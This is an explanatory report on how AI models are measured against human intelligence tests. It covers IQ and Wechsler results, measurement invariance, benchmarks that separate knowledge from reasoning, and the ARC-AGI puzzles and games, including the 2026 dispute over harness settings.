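Models score lower on the offline test than on the Mensa Norway test. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives both results for o3, a 2025 reasoning model. Jaš and Gams's *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* gives the best scores on each test in September 2025. The latest offline results, from July 2026, are in ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 scored 136 and was the first model to pass 130 on that test. Claude Fable 5 came second with 130.

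| | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Best scores, September 2025 | About 140 | About 125 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July to September 2026 | 145 | 136 | 9 |

Jaš and Gams suggest training on leaked questions as one explanation for the gap. The offline questions may also be harder, or Lott's conversion to IQ may be stricter. Giving both tests to the same people would help separate these explanations. The shrinking gap is also hard to interpret, because scores on the public test cannot go above 151.

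However, leaked questions probably don't explain most of the progress. Between May 2024 and September 2025, the best public score rose by about 60 points and the best offline score by about 55.

### Pictures turned into words

Early language models could not read the puzzles. In his March 2024 post *AIs ranked by IQ*, Lott reports that ChatGPT-4 went from "unscoreable" to an IQ of 85 once he described the puzzles in words.

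A model that is given a written description of a visual puzzle takes a different test from the one the norm sample took. The description solves part of the puzzle for the model, because whoever writes "a square with a dot in its upper left corner" has already decided that the square, the dot and its position matter. Words can also make a puzzle harder, since a symmetry that is obvious at a glance may take a paragraph to describe.

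AI models used to score much higher when test puzzles were described in text than when they were shown as pictures. In TrackingAI's figures for June 2025, o3 scored 133 on the public test from descriptions, which would put it in the top 2% of people, and 86 from the pictures, which would put it in the bottom fifth. A year later, the vision version of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test, the same as the text versions. For the best models, the gap has largely disappeared on this kind of puzzle.

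### The Wechsler scale and digit span

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which a psychologist gives in person, covers more than matrix puzzles and scores several abilities separately. In 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* reports that the chatbot got the maximum score on two subtests, including one of general knowledge. 网易 puts its verbal IQ at 155 and adds that ChatGPT could not name the father of Sebastian's children.

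Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google made a fuller comparison in 2024, with several language models and models that also handle images. Converted to the IQ scale, their results were:

| Part of the test | Percentile among people | IQ equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (most models) | 99.5th or higher | 139 or higher |
| Verbal comprehension | 98th or higher | 131 or higher |
| Perceptual reasoning (models that handle images) | 0.1th to 10th | 54 to 81 |

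The profile is jagged, so averaging the three parts would give a number near the human mean that described none of them. The low visual scores are from 2024 models, but the working memory result is misleading for a reason that also applies to newer models.

In digit span, a working memory subtest, the psychologist reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it, sometimes backwards. People find long strings hard because the digits are gone once spoken, but a language model still has the whole string in its input when it answers. Its score therefore shows that it can copy and reorder text, which is a different skill from holding something in mind.

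### The NeuroCognition battery

Haznitrama and colleagues, whose factor analysis of 156 models appeared earlier, designed their own battery with this problem in mind. NeuroCognition, released in March 2026, adapts three tests that psychologists use on people:

| Test | Task | Average for people |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | Find the missing piece of a pattern | 81% with pictures, 43% with strings of characters |
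| Spatial Working Memory | Search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that cannot hold one | 0.90 from memory, 0.98 with a record of past moves |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Match cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | 0.78 from memory, 0.84 with a record |

The box score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by a factor that falls with each avoidable error. In card sorting, the test-taker has to make five correct matches in a row before the rule changes. Someone who needs seven guesses scores 5/7, or 0.71, for that rule, and an unfinished rule scores zero.

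Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models always received a record of their past moves, so they had to use this information but not remember it. The human comparison is small, with eleven young adults on the box and card tests and nine on the text matrices. The 81% for picture matrices comes from an earlier study.

The best models matched or beat people on the text versions of all three tests. They did worse with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one version of the box test with pictures alone and 0.99 when text accompanied the same pictures. People blamed their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened. The stronger models had a record of the boxes they had opened but still reopened some without reason.

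People also largely agreed on which versions of the tests were harder, with a median correlation of 0.79 between two people's difficulty rankings. The rankings for GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) matched the human ones about as closely. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human rankings was near zero or negative.

### Unstable answers

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three attempts at the easy picture version of the box test under identical conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single attempt would have been almost uninformative. Scores also depended on the answer format. On the text matrices, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% when it chose from eight options and 38.5% when it had to write the answer, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%. The human participants averaged about the same in both formats.

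TrackingAI reduces this noise by averaging seven runs. It is also more lenient than a psychologist would be, since it asks a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer. But averaging hides the instability, which matters to anyone relying on the model. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. None of the 18 models did, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), though the best solved nearly every type of task at least once. Seven perfect runs on the Mensa puzzles means 245 right answers in a row, so a model can be very steady on hard puzzles and still make mistakes on everyday questions.

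### Measurement invariance

Digit span and the picture puzzles both lack measurement invariance, which a test needs in order to compare two groups. Measurement invariance means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of passing each item, whichever group they belong to.

An invented test of reasoning shows what happens otherwise. It has two items, worth one point each. One asks for nine digits backwards, and the other for the missing shape in a matrix. The chances of success are:

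| | Digits backwards | Missing shape | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, weak at reasoning | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Person, strong at reasoning | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Model, weak at reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Model, strong at reasoning | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Unlike the shape item, the digit item works differently in the two groups. By human norms, the weak model's score of 1.2 is closer to a strong reasoner's score than to a weak one's. Subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score would not correct this, because the digit item adds 0.7 to the weak model's score and only 0.2 to the strong model's.

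The remedy here is to drop the digit item. In a real test, nobody knows beforehand which items are faulty. Psychologists look for them by fitting the same factor model to both groups, then checking that the loadings match and that test-takers at the same level on the factor get the same average score on each test. This usually takes hundreds of test-takers per group, far more than the NeuroCognition study had.

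In the same study, however, the picture matrices were much easier than the text ones for people but harder for the models. This is a clear warning sign, because if both sets measured one ability in the same way for everyone, the set that was easier for people would also be easier for models.

### A study that found average IQs and almost no knowledge

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that human tests and language models are fundamentally incompatible. The study covers four broad abilities from CHC theory and reports IQs between 85 and 121 for eight models. According to its abstract, the same models answered almost no questions of crystallised knowledge correctly.

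Reddy scored every answer in two ways. Exact matching gives a point only if the answer is identical to the expected one, so "The capital of France is Paris" fails if the expected answer is "Paris". Low scores under this method could simply mean that the models wrote full sentences. In the other method, a second language model judged whether each answer contained the right idea.

But the study's results contradict its abstract. Every model scores 100% on the knowledge questions under exact matching, while the judge gives them only 25% to 62%. The lowest exact-match scores, between 0 and 20%, are in reading and writing. An answer identical to the key must contain the right idea, so at least one of the two scoring procedures must have failed, or the key was wrong. As printed, the judge's instructions assign a score of 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers.

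A scoring error is a much simpler explanation for the mismatch, which Reddy takes as proof that the human framework does not apply to machines. The IQs are also unreliable, because the study never gives the human averages needed to calculate them. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest IQ, at 121.4, even though Claude Opus 4.1, at 115, equalled or beat it on all four abilities under both methods. This study is not evidence that human tests suit language models badly, though they may well do so.

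### Tracking progress without human norms

A test can rank AI models correctly against each other even if it misplaces them relative to people. In the invented example, the strong model outscores the weak one. OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 Mensa puzzles right in 2024, well ahead of other models, and The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that it kept its lead on Lott's unpublished questions. Across the ten models in the NeuroCognition study, the average score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, though with so few models the true correlation could be as low as 0.5.

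Jaš and Gams defend IQ tests as a practical way to follow progress. Using a straight-line trend, they forecast a best offline score of 140 in June 2026, close to the 136 that GPT-5.6 reached in July. They also forecast 170 on the public test by September, but the maximum score on that test is 151. Two models have already reached that maximum, so the public test can't rank them against each other or against any better model. Following progress this way also doesn't require an IQ scale, because the number of right answers would rank the models just as well.

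The forum post *what ai scores while we can still keep score* proposes keeping the IQ scale but dropping the test, and scoring a machine in each field by how rare a person would have to be to match it. For example, about 7,000 of the 4.1 million Americans born in a year qualify for a mathematics competition called the AIME, or 1 in 600, which corresponds to a score of 144 on the IQ scale. The comparison is clear, but it gives a separate number for each field. The post gives AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program built to prove theorems, a score of 170 in mathematics, which doesn't indicate how the program would do on a vocabulary test.

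In 2012, David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo had already objected to human norms in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, their reply to Detterman's challenge. They agreed with him that IQ tests were a better guide than chess or a quiz show. But Dowe had helped write the 2003 program that earned a respectable IQ score, and they warned that the challenge might work only as an elaborate CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out software, and separate people from machines only until somebody wrote a program for it.

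Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argued that IQ tests depend on assumptions about who takes them. Test designers leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, because these do not help to rank people. A machine may fail at those tasks, and an IQ test would not reveal it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo preferred items like those in the C-test. Hernández-Orallo's later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposed describing AI systems by 14 abilities that may occur separately.

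## Telling knowledge from reasoning: tasks with changed rules or supplied facts

A right answer to a science question can come from memory, inference, or both. Suppose a model is asked how much oxygen 49 grams of potassium chlorate gives off when heated. It may recall the equation for the reaction and the atomic masses, then work out that 0.4 moles of the compound yield 0.6 moles of oxygen. Or it may remember the answer from the same exercise in its training text.

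A single test score cannot separate a model's knowledge from its reasoning. Suppose each question needs one fact and one inference, and success at one is independent of success at the other. A model that recalls 90% of the facts and gets 40% of the inferences right will score 36%, and so will a model with those figures reversed. If the next version of either model scores 54%, we can't tell from the score whether recall or inference improved. The distinction between knowledge and reasoning is close to the one between crystallised knowledge and fluid intelligence.

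### Adding in base 9

One way to tell knowledge from reasoning is to keep the steps of a familiar task but change a fact it depends on. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, the highest digit is 8, so 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 carried. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also gives 0 with 1 carried, so the answer is 100. A model that has learned addition as a general procedure should do about as well in either base.

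GPT-4, then the strongest model available, did not. These are its scores on 1,000 sums in each base, along with a simpler check on 200 questions:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Told to think step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Naming the next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Base 8 is hardly easier than base 9, but programmers use it, so it probably appears more often in training text. The 59-point gap between the two bases with the plain prompt is hard to explain without some effect of familiarity.

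The last row is a control for whether GPT-4 understood the changed rule. GPT-4 might have ignored the instruction and added in base 10, which would be a failure to follow the prompt rather than a failure to add. So for each changed task, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question whose answer depends on the new rule. In base 9, they asked which number comes next (after 18 comes 20), and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. Misunderstanding at that rate can't account for the drop. If GPT-4 got one carry in ten wrong and every sum needed two carries, it would still get 81% of the sums right, and with one wrong carry in five it would still get 64% right.

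A low score should be set aside when the model also does poorly on the control. An early version of Claude got almost no base 9 sums right, but it also named the next number in base 9 correctly less than half the time. It may not have understood the rule, so its low score is weak evidence about its arithmetic.

The drop in GPT-4's accuracy varied by task. With step-by-step prompts, its accuracy in judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 88% to 54% when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 did little better than chance, even though it had correctly answered every question about where the pieces now stood. On logic problems with premises that contradict common sense, such as "all corgis are reptiles", its accuracy fell only from 99% to 83%. For most tasks, models that did better on the ordinary version also did better on the changed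 one. Ordinary scores therefore give some information about reasoning, and Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum.

### The same kind of test on newer models

Those results are for a model from March 2023. In the most similar recent test, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*) had eight open reasoning models add and multiply numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once. In base 7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems were still unsolved after all 32 attempts.

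Counting a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is a generous standard. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on the first attempt and 98% right at least once in 32 attempts. Independent attempts with an 8% chance of success would produce at least one right answer 93% of the time. The 32-attempt figures are therefore not comparable with GPT-4's, which came from single attempts.

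Base 7 multiplication is difficult for reasons besides the unfamiliar base. The calculation is long, and it needs a times table that hardly anyone learns, in which 5 × 6 = 42. One model with 7 billion parameters failed to solve 6% of the three-digit problems and 74% of the four-digit ones.

All eight models are well behind the leading commercial systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and a model at that level is very unlikely to make mistakes on two-digit sums in base 9. A changed-rule test now has to be based on a much harder task to be useful for the best systems.

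### Invented rules and bare logic

When a task changes a familiar rule, a model's knowledge of the original can interfere. *KOR-Bench* (2024) avoids much of this interference by using invented rules and explaining them in the prompt. Its name stands for "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning", or reasoning that doesn't depend on what the model already knows. A question in this style might define a ◇ b as 2a + b and ask for 3 ◇ (1 ◇ 4), which is 12. Because the prompt defines ◇, a model can't fail for never having learned what it means, though it still has to know how to multiply and how to read a definition.

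Formal logic removes even more of the subject matter. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check and repair proofs about letters with no assigned meaning. A very easy problem would be to prove C from "A or B", "not A" and "if B then C". The proof language is small enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks each step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that such problems require fluid intelligence, because there are no facts to retrieve.

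They tested 24 models, and some that looked alike on ordinary mathematics turned out to be far apart:

| | MATH-500 (competition problems) | A ProofGrid proof-writing task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |

OpenAI's o4-mini also scored slightly higher than o3 on the AIME competition, but on a harder proof-writing task it scored 6% and o3 scored 22%.

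A gap like this could reflect a problem with reasoning or with strict notation. To separate the two, Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a proof checker that ignores small errors of form and finds the first real error. They conclude that leading models often plan a proof well but make mistakes when writing it out. Models also wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same steps on their own. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for this, since the models evidently could identify the steps as invalid.

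### Recall by itself

The opposite approach is to remove the need for inference. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short factual questions, each with a single answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test of this kind, built at Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question is which type of error JavaScript gives when a programmer tries to delete "super.prop". Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

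The main score is 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions, so declining to answer does not lower the score. When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the most right answers, at 39%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which is 49% of all questions, so its net score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. The net score therefore depends on both how much a model has stored and how well it avoids answering when it lacks the fact, and it is worth reading next to plain accuracy.

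Net scores did not follow general ability closely. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, outscored several newer models that ranked above it on Artificial Analysis's general index, which contained no pure recall test at the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version gives 15% of the weight to AA-Omniscience and another 10% to a test split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. A rise in the index can now come from gains in either reasoning or knowledge.

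The best recall scores have risen a lot over the past year, though scores can stall. GPT-5.5 once led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for accuracy with 57%, only a point above the older Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis later reported 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. An October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy, and the same model leads it with 68%. GPT-6 Astra is strong at mathematics but was not among the top three for accuracy on the earlier version, so it scored no higher than the third-placed model's 65%.

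Models of a given size do not seem to have become better at recalling facts over time. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models up to 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Across 93 open models, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size, within a margin of error whose upper end is a gain of about 4 percentage points a year. If recall had improved as fast as general benchmark scores have for models of a given size, the gain would have been about 15 percentage points a year.

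Li's explanation is that reasoning methods can be compressed but arbitrary facts cannot. Someone who knows only that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about nine bits to specify the year, and earlier studies estimated that a model can store two to four bits per parameter. If this is right, better training can improve a small model's reasoning without letting it store many more facts, and the top models' recent gains in recall probably come in good part from their larger size. The ADeLe battery, covered later, gives a fuller profile of how abilities vary with size.

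### Training a model to reason, and giving it the facts

Comparing different models leaves many other differences uncontrolled. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, changed one thing at a time. They trained copies of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, on mathematics and science problems.

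They also supplied facts. DeepSeek-R1 worked through each test question, and the researchers extracted general statements from its reasoning, such as definitions and mechanisms, and put them in front of the question. In 300 cases that they reviewed by hand, none of the statements gave away the answer. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the results were:

| | No added facts | Facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
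|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained to reason | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained to reason | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Supplying the facts helped both models more than the training did. The two gains were also roughly additive. Training alone raised Llama's score by 11.3 points and facts alone raised it by 15.4, a total of 26.7, while the two together raised it by 26.6. We would expect this if the training and the facts mostly removed different obstacles.

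The copies in the table had practised on science problems, so they might have learned some science as well. Other copies, trained only on mathematics, also improved on GPQA, Qwen to 39.5% and Llama to 36.2%. Li and colleagues then tested the original Qwen model and its maths-trained copy on individual facts from the copy's reasoning. The original got 72.3% right and the copy 73.0%, so the training had added almost no facts. But when the researchers gave the original the facts that the copy had brought up, it scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro, another broad exam, compared with 59.0% when given facts from its own reasoning. The maths-trained copy was therefore better at recalling relevant facts.

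DeepSeek-R1 also selected which facts to supply, and choosing which facts matter is part of solving a problem. Some of the benefit in the table's right-hand column must therefore come from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the gain from supplied facts overstates how much knowledge the small models lacked. Training by imitation can also weaken other abilities, as it did in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

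A cleaner comparison varies only how long one model thinks, since its stored knowledge stays the same. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 gained 3 points from longer thinking across ten science benchmarks. They then selected 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini had answered correctly only when thinking longer. GPT-5 gained 12 points on these questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about 2, so the benefit varies a good deal between models.

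### When the method is the missing knowledge

Wu and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, and a single example raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60% to 97%. GPT-4 had already shown that it understood the bases, so the examples probably gave it a reliable way to set out the sum. Whether GPT-4 had previously lacked reasoning or knowledge is debatable, because knowing a method is a kind of knowledge. Wu and colleagues stress that the gains levelled off and left a gap in base 9.

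Knowledge and reasoning are also difficult to separate in harder problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match. This is impossible exactly when the network contains a loop of odd length, so someone who knows that theorem can answer as soon as they spot such a loop, while someone who doesn't has to search. A test without such shortcuts measures search better, but it misses much of what makes an expert good at reasoning in their own field.

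Changing a rule can also make a task longer. A model may add 27 and 62 in base 9 by converting them to 25 and 56 in base 10, adding those to get 81, and converting the result back to 100. This takes several steps where base 10 addition needs one, and each step is a chance for error. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem with their music task, in which a model had to name a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step to the original task. Wu and colleagues suggest that relying on this method may itself be a sign of overfitting to the familiar key. That may be so, but a person who converts from base 9 is still reasoning well, only more slowly. Puzzles designed to need little knowledge, such as the ARC-AGI tests, avoid the problem because they have no familiar version to convert back to.

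## Fluid intelligence as learning efficiency: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test while he was a researcher at Google, because he thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. They mostly compared systems by their skill at fixed tasks such as board games and video games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a developer can give a program any amount of skill at a task by adding training data or building in knowledge of the task. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program's skill may instead come from the intelligence of its programmers or from millions of practice games.

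He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed a million.

### The formula, term by term

For a single task, Chollet's measure is

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

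A system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen set of tasks. Value is the importance the tester gives to the task, and skill is the level that counts as solving it. Priors are the share of the solution the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, also as a share of the solution. If a slow learner has to see information twice before absorbing it, the information counts twice.

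Generalization difficulty depends on how much the test differs from the training. Suppose a system learns to answer "false" for −0.75 and "true" for 0.15, and is then tested on −0.1, for which the right answer is "true". The shortest program that fits the training data may be "true if above zero", which fails the test. A longer program that copies the answer for the nearest known number passes. Generalization difficulty is the share of the successful program that is still missing given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that fits the training data.

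Chollet measures all these lengths by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did. If the shortest successful program is 1,000 bits long and a system's starting knowledge supplies 200 of them, its priors are 0.2. With value and skill both set to 1, three invented systems compare as follows:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
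| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Program written for the task | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All three systems solve the task, but the third started with almost the whole answer. The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.

Nobody can calculate the exact result of Chollet's formula, or of Legg and Hutter's. Chollet offered his as a guide for designing tests and granted that other definitions may be just as valid. He rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for all possible agents because he thinks intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that the only range we can sensibly assess is the one that matters to people.

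### Core knowledge and a sample puzzle

People have built-in knowledge too, so a fair test has to assume the same priors for people and machines. Chollet took his list from the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler set out in 2007. According to this theory, people are born with assumptions of four kinds:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect each other only by contact.
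- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

His test uses no language, no arrows and no pictures of familiar things such as cats.

The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. A puzzle typically gives about three pairs of grids that show a "before" and an "after", followed by a new "before" grid. The test-taker has to draw the whole "after" grid, including its size, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts. Here is an invented puzzle, much easier than most, in which R is red and B is blue:

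```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
before   after      before   after      before
.....    .....      .R...    .....      .....
R...B    ...RB      .....    .....      B..RR
.....    .....      .....    .R...      .....
.....    .....      .B...    .B...      .....
```

"Move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second, where red moves two cells down. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both. The test grid has two red cells side by side. A solver who sees them as one object slides them left together, so the second row becomes `BRR..` and the other rows stay empty. The examples never show that adjacent red cells form one object, so the solver has to assume it from core knowledge.

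### How AI systems overtook the grid puzzles

In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program tried many combinations of hand-written steps and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Language models did much worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

Two methods then raised scores quickly. One was test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before answering. It reached 53.5% in the 2024 contest. The other was extended reasoning, which OpenAI's o3 used in December 2024 to score 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. o3 had trained on ARC's public puzzles but not on the hidden ones in the test. Chollet announced a harder successor to the test in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation he and the entrepreneur Mike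 Knoop set up to run the tests and contests.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and used the same kind of grids as the first version. Its puzzles require solvers to work through several steps, apply rules in sequence, or read shapes as symbols. A typical puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The puzzles were tested on more than 400 untrained people to confirm that people could solve them.

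The winning contest entry in 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial systems scored higher but cost more. ARC Prize (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle and a system from the company Poetiq at 54% for $30. Much of the year's progress came from refinement loops, in which a system improves its answer over several rounds. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one such system, which runs its code for a puzzle, checks the result, fixes errors, and combines several independent runs.

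The results of the 2026 contest came out on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed 85%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that all the winning systems are open source and can run offline, so they do not depend on calling a commercial model over the internet.

### Games without instructions

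ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize built 135 games, 25 public and 110 hidden. To keep them distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

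The score depends on how many actions a player takes. ARC Prize had ten people try each game for the first time. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An AI system's score on a level is

(human baseline / system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5 out of 15. If a system finishes the first level at the human pace and the next two with twice as many actions, then gets stuck, its score for the game is

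(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

If it had matched the human pace on all three levels, it would have scored 40%. The test caps the credit for beating the baseline so that one lucky shortcut cannot inflate the score.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

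At launch, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard.

### The harness dispute

An AI model plays these games through a harness, software that gives it tasks, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carries the model's visible replies forward from one move to the next.

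In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this harness. The result puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and completed a *Pokémon* game. OpenAI's engineers identified two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

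OpenAI then used two settings from its own products, one that retains the model's private reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarizes the older parts of a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new figure was higher than the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores are probably not comparable, because Opus 5's seems to come from the hidden games and OpenAI's from the public games, which are easier. Opus 5's score was about four times the previous record, which is consistent with that record being GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games.

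ARC Prize used a common harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because a harness can contain its designer's solution to the game. In early tests, researchers built a harness with only three of the public games to work from. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The designers' strategy helped on some games but not others, so the 97.1% is poor evidence of the model's own ability to learn.

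Retained reasoning is different because it adds no knowledge about the games. In his reply, quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, and asked them to report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores for such models, one with the standard harness and one with a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and handling long conversations.

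The difference between the two is large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 results, and Faisal gives those for December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 points with the adapters. The adapter scores are near 100%, which leaves little room for a gap, but the standard score evidently also reflects how well a model writes notes to itself. Writing such notes is a useful skill, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. However, a model that writes poor notes may still be able to work out unfamiliar rules.

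The adapter is the fairer condition for comparing the model with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking, but they could not run code. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that allowed code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The score with all its tools is probably the right one for judging what a product can do, but it is less useful for comparing the model with an unaided person.

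### Action efficiency and cost

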